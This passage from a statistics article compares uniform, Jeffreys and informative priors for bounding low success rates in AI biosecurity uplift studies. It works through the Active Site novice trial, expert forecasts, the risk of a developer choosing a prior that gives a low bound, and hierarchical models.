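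In their later article on the rule of three, Tuyl and colleagues say that only two of the common default priors agree with 3/*n*, the uniform prior and the less familiar Zellner prior. They take this as support for the uniform prior. The argument works for people who already accept 3/*n* as the right answer, but a defender of the Jeffreys prior can reply that 3/*n* is designed to hold in the worst case and a credible bound need not.

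Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, makes a similar case for outcomes with more than two categories. He finds a newer "overall objective" prior inadequate when some categories have zero counts, and sees no need to replace the uniform prior. He notes that Jeffreys himself proposed the uniform prior for that model.

After 20 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.0% with the Jeffreys prior and 13.3% with the uniform prior. Someone who holds the uniform prior gives an 86% probability to the rate being below the Jeffreys bound, so in their view that bound has a 14% chance of being too low, nearly three times the intended 5%. Someone who holds the Jeffreys prior gives a 98% probability to the rate being below the uniform bound, so they would consider that bound somewhat higher than necessary. In a safety study, setting the bound too low is usually worse than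 setting it too high.

### Uniform on which scale?

The main theoretical objection to the uniform prior is that a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another, so the results depend on the scale the researcher chose. Agresti recounts that the statistician R. A. Fisher made this objection in 1956.

The objection applies directly to multi-step tasks. Suppose a task has three steps and people pass each step at the same rate *r*, so the overall success rate is *r*^3. One researcher puts a uniform prior on the overall rate. Another puts a uniform prior on *r*, which seems just as neutral but is equivalent to a Beta(1/3, 1) prior on the overall rate. The second prior gives a 22% chance that the overall rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the first. After 20 failures, the first researcher's bound is 13.3% and the second's is 6.9%.

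Jeffreys designed his prior to avoid this. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a rate from nearby rates. For the binomial model, the Fisher information is *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the prior is proportional to *p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). A researcher who applies the rule to *r* and one who applies it to *r*^3 get the same prior for the overall rate, and both get a bound of 9.0%.

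This is an advantage because two teams cannot reach different bounds just by describing the task differently. But consistency does not make 9.0% correct, because Jeffreys' rule depends only on the mathematical form of the experiment and so gives the same prior for easy and hard tasks. The three-step example also shows that knowing a task requires several steps in a row is a reason to expect a low success rate, which a uniform prior on the overall rate ignores.

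### How often the bounds are too low

Defenders of the Jeffreys prior also cite coverage, the proportion of studies in which an interval contains the true rate. Brown and colleagues compared several two-sided intervals, averaging their coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1. The Jeffreys interval's average was very close to the intended 95% even in small studies, and slightly better than the Wilson interval's. They recommended either interval for studies of 40 people or fewer. They called the exact Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless a researcher strictly needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

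They also found that the coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops steeply when the true rate is close to zero, because its upper limit at zero successes is too small. To fix this, they replaced that limit with the exact one. For 20 participants, this raises the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval from 11.7% to 16.8%. Their modified interval therefore doesn't use the Jeffreys limit when there are no successes, which matters to anyone citing their article in support of the Jeffreys prior for such a study.

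Their explanation for the good performance of the Jeffreys interval also does not hold when no participants succeed. They show that it closely follows the "mid-P" version of the exact interval, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and so avoids some of the exact interval's excess width. But when none of 20 participants succeed, the one-sided mid-P limit is 10.9%, well above the Jeffreys bound of 9.0%. They also describe the Jeffreys upper limit as the exact limit for half a success fewer than observed, which would be minus half a success in this case.

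*Statistical Science* printed the article with comments from other statisticians. Malay Ghosh supported the Jeffreys prior with the theoretical result that, as samples grow, its one-sided bounds come closer to the intended coverage than those of any other prior. That result assumes a fixed true rate, which means the expected number of successes grows with the sample, so it gives little reassurance about a count of zero. Ghosh noted that small samples need some adjustment. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disagreed that an interval that is too wide is as bad as one that misses the true rate too often. They found that the Jeffreys interval was the most prone of the three recommended intervals to miss when the true rate lay between 5% and 20%, a range that matters in many uplift studies.

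If 20 participants are tested and the true rate is just above 9.0%, 15% of studies will have no successes, and the one-sided Jeffreys bound will be too low in all of them. Its error rate stays above 5% until the true rate reaches 13.9%. The one-sided uniform bound is too low in at most 5.8% of studies for true rates up to 20%.

The Jeffreys prior looks more reliable when its performance is averaged over a range of true rates. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, its bound is at or above the true rate in 96% of studies with 20 participants, compared with 99% for the uniform prior. A team that wants bounds close to their stated confidence across many tasks could therefore reasonably prefer the Jeffreys prior. The average offers little reassurance for a single study that has to rule out a 10% success rate, because the Jeffreys bound fails most often in a range of true rates that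 includes 10%.

### What AI-evaluation statisticians recommend

The same problem arises in AI evaluations with few test questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the central limit theorem for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve, and the Wald interval relies on that approximation. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some of the paper's Wald intervals have zero width and others extend beyond the possible range of 0 to 100%.

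They then tested several methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates from the uniform prior and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. For each dataset, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and checked whether each interval contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

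The Wald intervals missed the true rate too often at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did badly. If all 20 results are failures, for example, every resample is also 20 failures, so the interval has no width. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from the uniform prior came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend either Wilson intervals or the uniform prior.

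The simulation is good evidence against the Wald interval and the bootstrap, but it provides little evidence about which default prior is best. If the true rates are drawn from the uniform prior, credible intervals calculated with that prior are mathematically guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. The simulation did not include Jeffreys intervals, which would have done equally well if the rates had been drawn from the Jeffreys prior.

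Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on true rates that were not drawn from the uniform prior. When the rates clustered around 17%, the uniform-prior intervals were too wide in small samples. Other tests fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. Success and failure are interchangeable in this model, so the 95% test is equivalent to one at 5%. That was the fixed rate closest to zero, but many uplift studies may involve rates of 1% or less.

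They write that they chose uniform priors so that only the benchmark results would determine the error bars. That is a fair description when a model gets some questions right and some wrong, but not when there are no successes, because switching to another standard default prior can then lower the bound by a third.

The two recommended methods, the Wilson interval and the uniform prior, also agree less well in one-sided use. When none of 20 participants succeed, both put the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval at 16.1%, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 11.9% with Wilson and 13.3% with the uniform prior.

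Their code for the uniform prior cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior. When none of 20 people succeed, this gives an interval from 0.1% to 16.1%. The 0.1% comes entirely from the prior, but a reader could take it as evidence that some people can do the task. Brown and colleagues avoid this by setting the lower end of their Jeffreys interval to zero when there are no successes. A one-sided upper bound also avoids the problem.

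The uniform prior is the safer default for such a study. Its bound almost matches the exact limit, and its error rate stays close to 5% for the low success rates at issue. Reporting the Jeffreys bound next to it shows readers how much the result depends on the prior. If moving the bound from 13.3% to 9.0% would change a decision, more participants or better background knowledge would help more than further argument about defaults.

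*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and recommends informative priors, because different default priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no successes. The uniform and Jeffreys priors differ mainly in how much probability they put on very low rates. Twenty failures can't establish how likely such rates are, but people who have watched novices attempt similar tasks may know something about it.

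## Putting outside knowledge into the prior

An informative prior adds what researchers already know about a task to the estimate. A sound prior improves the estimate most when successes are scarce, but a small study has too few successes to correct a wrong one.

### The case against default priors

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that an analysis using a default prior cannot be called objective, because different default priors give different bounds. They add that symmetric default priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

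Their main example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes body structures visible on scans. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's risk. They assume that the new agent probably resembles the old one, so they set the prior mean at 0.15% and put a 95% probability on a risk below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% credible bound is 0.11%. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's weight from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, the bound never rises above 0.4%.

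In the other example, Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. The test had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, which has a mean of 1 in 1,000. The 13,000 negatives lowered the mean to 1 in 14,000. Since the disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, Casey's chance of having it was 5.3%. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate would have put her chance at 1.8%, which is one reason Winkler and colleagues warn against using upper bounds in later calculations.

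Engineers had the same trouble with default priors when they studied systems with many parts. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, describes an emergency cooling system in nuclear power plants that could fail in several ways. Seven years of data put its overall failure probability at 5.8%. When he analysed each year separately, with a Jeffreys prior for every type of failure, all seven estimates were higher than 5.8%. Each prior had a mean of 50%, and a single year contained too few tests to outweigh it. A researcher who gives every step of a long laboratory task its own default prior would likewise pull each step's estimated success rate towards 50%.

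These examples give good reason to use background knowledge, but the knowledge in them is unusually reliable. Radiologists had used the old contrast agent for a long time. Researchers often have only a small pilot and some opinions when the AI model is new and few novices have tried the task.

### Building a prior from a mean and a weight

The simplest way to build a beta prior is to choose its mean, *m*, and its weight, *w*, which is the number of participants the prior should count for. The parameters are then

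*a* = *m* × *w* and *b* = (1 − *m*) × *w*.

If a beta prior has mean *m* and weight *w*, and *s* of *n* participants succeed, the posterior mean is (*mw* + *s*)/(*w* + *n*). For example, a mean of 12% and a weight of ten give a Beta(1.2, 8.8) prior. If none of 20 participants succeed, the posterior mean is 1.2/30, or 4%.

Most experts can suggest a mean but find it hard to express their confidence as a number of participants. It helps to ask how many failures in a row would make them halve their estimate. If the prior has mean *m* and weight *w*, then *n* failures lower the mean to *mw*/(*w* + *n*), which is half of *m* when *n* equals *w*. An expert who would go from 12% to 6% after ten straight failures therefore has a prior with a weight of ten participants.

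Winkler and colleagues prefer to ask for the mean and a high or low percentile, then fit a distribution to the answers. This avoids imaginary participants, but two answers may not be enough to determine the prior. Their contrast-agent prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96). Beta(0.22, 148) also has a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability of a risk below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, however, its bound is 0.35%, three times the bound from their prior.

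The two priors differ mainly in their medians. The median risk is about 1 in 5,000 under Beta(0.22, 148), but below 1 in 100 million under the prior they used. Few doctors would think a new agent had an even chance of being that safe. Asking the experts for the median as well, or showing them what the fitted prior implied, would have exposed the problem.

### Discounting a pilot or a related study

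Researchers can also build a prior from an earlier study. If they think it is as relevant as the new one, they can add its successes and failures to the prior in full. Otherwise, they can first multiply both counts by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the result a power prior.

Suppose a new trial repeats the Active Site tasks with 20 novices who have no AI access, and none completes all three. The original internet arm had five successes and 71 failures. With a discount of 0.2, these count as one success and 14.2 failures. Adding them to a uniform prior gives Beta(2, 15.2), and the 20 new failures update this to Beta(2, 35.2).

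| Share of the old data counted | Prior for the new trial | Posterior mean, none of 20 | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| 20% | Beta(2, 15.2) | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| 50% | Beta(3.5, 36.5) | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 100% | Beta(6, 72) | 6.1% | 10.5% |

The old data raise the mean because five people succeeded in the earlier trial. They also lower the upper bound because data from 76 people make very high rates less plausible.

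The size of the discount is a matter of judgment. It depends on how similar the participants, tasks and time limits were and, for an AI arm, on how much the models have changed. The internet arm of the 2025 trial is a reasonable guide to what novices can do without AI in a repeat of that trial, but the AI arm is a much weaker guide to what they can do with newer models.

Discounting also can't correct a bias, because it widens the prior but leaves the old success rate at its centre. If the Active Site team had used its pilot-based planning figure of 18.8% for the internet arm as a prior mean, with a weight of 76 people, the posterior mean would have been 12.7%, almost twice the observed rate. Cutting the weight to ten would have lowered the estimate to 8.0%, but the prior would still have raised it above the observed rate. If a pilot was easier than the main study, researchers need to lower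 the prior mean as well as the weight.

### When experts can say very little

Reliability engineers often have to estimate the failure rate of equipment that has never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014) survey their options in *Zero failure data*. Engineers can report a pessimistic figure, such as an exact upper limit or the result of a default prior. They can borrow data from similar equipment, or split a system into parts that have their own failure records. If they have only a rough idea of the average rate, they can use a constrained noninformative prior.

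Atwood designed that prior for analysts who can justify a mean and nothing else. It fixes the mean and is otherwise as spread out as possible, on the scale where the Jeffreys prior is flat. His table of beta approximations gives Beta(0.33, 2.4) for a mean of 12%, which has a weight of less than three participants, and Beta(0.48, 48) for a mean of 1%, which has a weight of about 48. If none of 20 people succeed, the second prior gives a 95% upper bound of less than 3%, compared with 9.0% under the ordinary Jeffreys prior. The word "noninformative" is misleading because assuming an average rate of 1% already adds a lot of information.

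Longford (2009), in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors*, asks even less of experts. When every outcome is zero, an expert only has to say which "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors, if any, are plausible.

A simple decision shows why such a question can be enough. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if the posterior mean success rate with AI is above 2%, and none of 20 participants succeed. The posterior mean is exactly 2% when

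*m* = 0.02 × (*w* + 20)/*w*.

Every prior that satisfies this equation is on the border between the two choices. The borderline prior mean is 22% with a weight of two, 10% with a weight of five and 6% with a weight of ten. The developer can show these combinations to a biologist and ask whether any of them would have been reasonable before the study. If the biologist rejects them all because novices almost never complete such work, every plausible prior leads to the same decision. If some are plausible, 20 failures are too few to determine the decision.

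Judging a specific prior is usually easier than inventing one. But the answer applies to only one decision, so a second developer with a threshold of 1% would have to ask about different priors.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial allows a rare test of expert priors. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for the internet arm, where 6.6% succeeded, and 27% for the AI arm, where 5.2% succeeded.

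The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The institute cautions that the groups were small, but when it resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

Suppose a researcher had turned the overall medians into priors with a weight of ten participants each. The prior is Beta(1.2, 8.8) for the internet arm and Beta(2.7, 7.3) for the AI arm. Adding five successes among 76 people and four among 77 gives

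internet only: (1.2 + 5)/(10 + 76) = 7.2%

AI plus internet: (2.7 + 4)/(10 + 77) = 7.7%.

The AI arm had the lower observed rate but now has the higher estimate. The order reversed because the priors added 1.5 more imaginary successes to the AI arm than to the internet arm, while the internet arm had only one more real success. Any prior weight above about seven participants has the same effect.

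| Prior | Internet only | AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| None (observed rates) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Overall median forecasts, weight of ten | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Overall median forecasts, weight of two | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Overall median forecasts, Atwood's constrained priors | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Superforecasters' medians, weight of ten | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Virologists' medians, weight of ten | 9.3% | 9.2% |
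| One shared prior (mean 19.5%), weight of ten | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| One shared prior (mean 19.5%), weight of two | 6.9% | 5.6% |

The original order returns if the researcher gives the forecasts a weight of two or uses Atwood's priors. It also returns if the researcher uses only the superforecasters' forecasts or only the virologists', although the arms' estimates are then almost equal. The reversal therefore depends on whose forecasts the researcher uses and how much weight they get, and neither choice has an obvious right answer.

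The shared prior has a mean halfway between the two forecasts. It adds the same imaginary results to both arms, so when the arms are about the same size it cannot reverse their order. It does pull the two rates together, which shrinks any real difference, but with a weight of ten the effect is small. If the trial had gone as planned, with about 14 successes in the internet arm and 31 in the AI arm, the shared prior would have given 18.5% and 37.9%, close to the raw rates of 18.4% and 40.3%. A shared prior is better for finding out whether AI helps, because using separate priors assumes part of the answer.

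None of these estimates is firm evidence that one arm did better. With separate forecast priors and a weight of ten, the posterior probability that the AI arm has the higher success rate is only slightly above one half. With uniform priors, it is slightly above one third.

The forecasters' later answers show how easily a researcher could give the prior too much weight. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters took part in a second one, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median forecast for the AI arm of a repeat in 2026 was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. A beta prior with a mean of 7% and that spread has a weight of more than 500 participants, although the forecasters' main new evidence was a trial with 77 people in its AI arm. The narrow range measures how much the forecasters agreed after reading the same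 results, so it is a poor guide to how far the true rate might be from 7%.

### Biased forecasts

Errors like those in the first survey have also appeared elsewhere. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the size of the effects. Hong and colleagues cite this work as context for their own trial's forecasts. The projects came from social science, so the size of the bias may differ for laboratory tasks.

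The same analysis partly supports using forecasts as priors, because the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were larger. A researcher could keep the forecasters' ranking of tasks or models and reduce the predicted gains. The right reduction is hard to estimate from one trial in which the forecast for the AI arm was five times too high.

Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, which is consistent with the virologists' poor performance. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a researcher who weights each expert's prior by that expert's confidence could give the most weight to the worst forecasts.

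Forecasts that are too high make a safety bound more cautious. In the AI arm, the forecast prior with a weight of ten raises the 95% credible bound from 11.4% under a uniform prior to 12.9%. But the same forecasts distort an estimate of how much AI helps, because the forecasters overestimated the AI arm much more than the internet arm.

### Priors chosen to give a low bound

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a prior that favours low success rates. If none of 20 participants succeed, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 13.9%. A Beta(1, 39) prior, with a mean of 2.5%, lowers that limit to just under 5%. A critic would quickly notice that this prior carries as much weight as 40 participants, twice as many as the study had.

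The developer can get an even lower bound from a prior that looks weaker. Beta(0.1, 3.9) also has a mean of 2.5% but a weight of only four participants, and it gives a bound of 2.4%. The bound is lower because this prior puts a 60% probability on success rates below 1 in 1,000, compared with 4% under Beta(1, 39). Readers therefore need to see the prior's full shape, or at least how much probability it puts on very low rates.

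One safeguard is to register the prior before the study, which stops anyone from trying several priors on the results and reporting the most convenient one. Registration is practical for uplift studies, since the Active Site team registered its statistical analysis plan before learning who was in which arm. But a developer that expects no successes can still register Beta(0.1, 3.9) in advance. The safeguard is stronger if an outside group sets the prior, which for this trial could have been based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

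Researchers can also check whether the prior and the data conflict by calculating how often the prior would produce a count as low as the one observed. Under the forecast prior for the internet arm, five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur 41% of the time, so there is no sign of conflict. Under the forecast prior for the AI arm, four or fewer among 77 would occur only 3.9% of the time. This suggests that the data conflict with the prior that produced the reversal, which is a good reason to ask why the forecasts were wrong before relying on the 7.7% estimate.

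The check is poor at detecting priors that are too low. Under a Beta(0.1, 3.9) prior, there is an 83% chance that none of 20 participants will succeed, so a study with no successes appears to confirm the prior even if the developer set it far too low.

### Priors that give way to the data

Ordinary beta priors can keep estimates far from the data when the priors are wrong. In *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (probabilistic safety assessment), Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010) compared several priors for a pump expected to fail to start about once in 1,000 attempts. In their example, engineers then try the pump 50 times. Even if it failed 25 times, the constrained noninformative prior would give an estimated failure probability of only about 5%.

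They compared it with a prior that places a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, on the log odds of failure. This prior still moderates the estimate when there are no failures or one failure in 50 attempts, but with two or more, the estimate follows the data closely.

A mixture prior combines two or more distributions, each with its own probability. Kelly and colleagues gave a 99% probability to a pump in normal condition and 1% to a degraded pump that fails about once in 100 attempts. If the pump fails often, the probability shifts to the degraded state, but that state's distribution still limits how far the estimated failure rate can move. After ten failures in 50 attempts, the estimate is 5.75%, well below the observed 20%.

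For the AI arm of the Active Site trial, a researcher could include the forecasters' view without assuming it was right by mixing two priors with equal probability. The first, Beta(1.2, 8.8), is the forecast prior for the internet arm and represents the view that AI makes little difference. The second, Beta(2.7, 7.3), represents the view that AI helps as much as forecasters expected. Four successes among 77 people are 4.6 times as likely under the first view, so its probability rises from 50% to 82%. The posterior mean is then 6.3%, below the 7.2% estimate for the internet arm, and the reversal disappears.

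### Showing results under several priors

The simplest protection against a badly chosen prior is to report the bound under several different priors. A sceptical prior reflects doubt that AI helps, while a pessimistic prior puts substantial probability on a high success rate with AI. The table applies five priors to a study in which none of 20 participants succeed and to the AI arm of the Active Site trial.

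| Prior for the AI arm | 95% bound, none of 20 | 95% bound, 4 of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice, Beta(0.1, 3.9) | 2% | 10% |
| Sceptical: forecast for the internet arm, Beta(1.2, 8.8) | 11% | 11% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 13% | 11% |
| Forecast for the AI arm, Beta(2.7, 7.3) | 19% | 13% |
| Pessimistic: virologists' forecast, Beta(4, 6) | 25% | 15% |

The highest bound is about one and a half times the lowest with four successes among 77 people, but about ten times the lowest with none among 20. After 20 failures, a developer that has to rule out a 10% success rate can do so only with its own prior, not with any of the other four. Readers can tell that the reassuring bound came from the prior only if they see the whole table rather than just the first row.

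## Modelling participants and tasks together

A study usually records much more than its primary outcome. In the Active Site trial, that outcome was nine successes among 153 people over eight weeks, but counting each of the five tasks separately gives 279 successes among 765 results. A hierarchical model can use all of these results because it jointly estimates how people differ in skill, how tasks differ in difficulty and how much AI helps with each task.

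Those 765 results carry less information than one result each from 765 people would, because each person supplies five of them. Researchers have to decide which results count as independent trials before adding them together.

### What counts as a trial

Novices differ in their probability of success. The binomial model assumes they don't, but it still works if researchers sample people independently and record one outcome for each. Suppose half of a population can never complete a task and the other half completes it 10% of the time. A randomly chosen person then has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that 20 people all fail is 36%, the same as if everyone had a 5% chance. The exact limit is still valid, but it applies to the average rate in the population and does not show whether everyone has a similar chance or only a skilled minority can succeed.

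Repeated attempts by one person are not independent, because someone who has failed four times is probably less able than average. In the Active Site trial, participants made a median of four attempts at cell culture in the internet arm and three in the AI arm. For micropipetting, a warm-up task in measuring small volumes, the medians were eight and five. Hong and colleagues recorded whether each person ever succeeded, so the extra attempts did not inflate the sample size. If they had counted every submission as a separate observation, the most persistent people would have had the most influence on the result.

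Grouping participants into teams also reduces the number of trials. If 20 people work in five teams of four, the study has five outcomes. If every team fails, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 45%, and it applies to teams rather than individuals.

Shared sessions are harder to handle because a broken incubator can make everyone in a room fail on the same day. Active Site ran morning and afternoon sessions and kept the two arms in separate spaces. Participants worked alone, but a fault in one space would have affected only one arm, and analysts could not have distinguished its effect from that of AI in the results.

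In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the number of results per person varied widely. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through many written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds typically did one coding task each. Collecting more answers from the first group would not increase the number of people studied.

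### Twenty people with five attempts each

The beta-binomial distribution describes counts when people differ and each makes several attempts. It assumes that each person has their own success rate, drawn from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. In a default or informative prior, the beta distribution describes a researcher's uncertainty about one rate. In this model it describes real differences between people. The probability that a person succeeds in exactly *k* of *m* attempts is

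P(*k*) = C(*m*, *k*) × B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *m* − *k*)/B(*a*, *b*),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's probabilities add up to one.

The average success rate per attempt, *μ* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the intra-person correlation, *ρ* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), summarise the distribution. The correlation measures how closely one person's attempts agree. After one success, the chance that the same person's next attempt succeeds is *μ* + *ρ*(1 − *μ*). If the average rate is 5% and the correlation is 0.5, a person who has succeeded once has a 52.5% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

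Suppose 20 people make five attempts each and all 100 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the study has 100 trials, and the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%. If each person's attempts always have the same outcome, the study effectively has 20 trials, and the limit is 13.9%.

A correlation of 0.5 falls between these cases. It makes *a* + *b* equal to 1, so *a* is *μ* and *b* is 1 − *μ*, and the probability that one person fails five times simplifies to

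(1 − *μ*) × (1 − *μ*/2) × (1 − *μ*/3) × (1 − *μ*/4) × (1 − *μ*/5).

Each factor is the probability of another failure given the failures so far. The factors rise towards 1 because every failure makes it more likely that the person cannot do the task. Raising the product to the 20th power and setting the result equal to 5% gives a limit of about 6.4%. About 45 independent failures would give the same limit as these 100.

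| Correlation between a person's attempts | 95% upper limit per attempt, no successes in 20 × 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
| 0.8 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% |

Researchers cannot tell from the data which row to use. If nobody can do the task, 100 failures are certain whatever the correlation, so every correlation fits the data equally well. Five successes by one person would suggest a high correlation, while one success each by five people would suggest a low one. With no successes, researchers have to assume a value or take one from a similar study. Active Site made a related assumption when it planned its trial, setting the correlation between success at cell culture and success at virus production to 0.40.

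The limit depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the correlation. If most people can never do the task and the rest all succeed at the same rate, a correlation of 0.5 gives a limit of 7.6% instead of 6.4%. Neither model accounts for learning, although people who repeat a laboratory task usually improve.

Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating the share of people who succeed at least once in five attempts. Each person then supplies one outcome, so the limit is 13.9% regardless of how correlated a person's attempts are. This rate is often more relevant to someone worried about a persistent novice.

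Correlation also affects whether a study should recruit more people or give each person more attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the attempts to ten per person lowers the upper limit on the success rate per attempt from 6.4% to 5.0%, while doubling the number of people to 40 lowers it to 3.2%. Both designs use 200 attempts in total.

### How partial pooling works

A logistic model extends this reasoning to several tasks. It works with the log odds of success, which can take any value, so effects can be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. If *p* is the probability that person *i* succeeds at task *t*, then

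log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α*ₜ + *β*ₜ × AIᵢ + *u*ᵢ,

where *α*ₜ is the task effect, which is higher for easier tasks, and AIᵢ is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else. The arm effect *β*ₜ is the change in log odds that AI brings on task *t*, so *e* raised to the power *β*ₜ is the odds ratio for that task. The person effect *u*ᵢ is positive for people who are better than average at all the tasks.

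The model becomes hierarchical when each group of effects has its own distribution:

*α*ₜ ~ Normal(*α*, *σ*_α²)

*β*ₜ ~ Normal(*β*, *σ*_β²)

*u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *σ*_u²).

The model estimates these averages and spreads from the data, along with the individual effects. If the AI effects appear similar on every task, the estimated *σ*_β is small and the model pulls the task estimates strongly towards their average. If the effects appear very different, the estimated *σ*_β is large and each task's estimate stays close to its own data. This is called partial pooling, a compromise between treating the tasks as unrelated and assuming that AI has the same effect on all of them.

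A simplified calculation shows its effect on the Active Site results. It leaves out the person effects and fixes *σ*_β instead of estimating it. Each task's log odds ratio is then a weighted average of its own raw value and the average across tasks, with

weight on the task's own value = *σ*_β²/(*σ*_β² + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard error of the raw value. For molecular cloning, *s* is 0.43. If *σ*_β is 0.3, cloning's own result gets a weight of 33% and the average across tasks gets the other 67%.

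| Task | Raw odds ratio | *σ*_β = 1 | *σ*_β = 0.3 | *σ*_β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.44 | 1.40 |

Cloning was the only task on which the AI arm did worse. Moderate pooling moves the estimated effect on cloning from slight harm to slight benefit, although the cloning data have not changed. The five raw odds ratios differ no more than expected by chance, which favours a small *σ*_β. But five tasks are too few to distinguish a spread of 0.3 from zero, so the prior on *σ*_β can affect the answer.

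### Active Site's four models

Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models after the trial because low success rates had left their planned comparisons with little power. The models differed in whether they included person effects and whether they estimated each task independently or partially pooled the tasks, with one model for each combination. They describe their priors as weakly informative, meaning that the priors loosely constrain the parameters to a reasonable range. The priors' numerical values are in the published code.

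Hong and colleagues chose between the models by leave-one-out cross-validation. Each model's score is the sum, over all results, of the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true outcome when predicting that result from the others. A score closer to zero means better predictions. They used an approximation that avoids refitting the model for each result.

| Model | Score, all 153 participants (standard error) | Score, 128 regular attenders (standard error) |
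|---|---|---|
| Person effects, tasks pooled | −309.0 (15.6) | −269.7 (14.5) |
| Person effects, tasks independent | −310.8 (15.9) | −271.1 (15.0) |
| No person effects, tasks pooled | −362.7 (15.9) | −305.9 (14.7) |
| No person effects, tasks independent | −364.9 (16.3) | −307.6 (15.2) |

Adding person effects improves the model's score by more than 50 points among all participants. This is strong evidence that some people did better than others across tasks, although part of the improvement may come from including the 25 people who did not attend regularly. Among regular attenders, the improvement is still about 36 points.

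Pooling the tasks improves the score by only 1.8 points among all participants and 1.4 among regular attenders. Both gains are far smaller than the standard errors of about 15, but those errors overstate the uncertainty in the comparison because the models predict the same results and tend to predict the same ones poorly. The standard error of the difference would be a better measure, but the published table omits it. Even so, a gain of 1.8 points over 765 results means that the pooled model gave the true outcome only about 0.2% more probability on average. Cross-validation therefore supports including person effects but gives almost no reason to prefer pooling the tasks.

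It also tests a much easier prediction than the one that matters most here, which is how much AI would help with a new task. When the method hides one person's cloning result, the model still has that person's other four results and everyone else's cloning results. A direct test would hide all the results for one task, but the trial had only five tasks.

### How the estimated risk ratio rises from 0.79 to 1.32

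The pooled model with person effects estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The model gives a 78% probability that AI helped. That probability was slightly above one third when the only data were the nine full completions and the two success rates had uniform priors.

The raw ratio can be split into steps, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

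| Step | Internet only | AI plus internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 |
| Virus production, among those who succeeded at cell culture | 9 of 42 | 14 of 53 | 1.23 |
| Cloning, among those who succeeded at both | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 0.51 |
| All three tasks | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |

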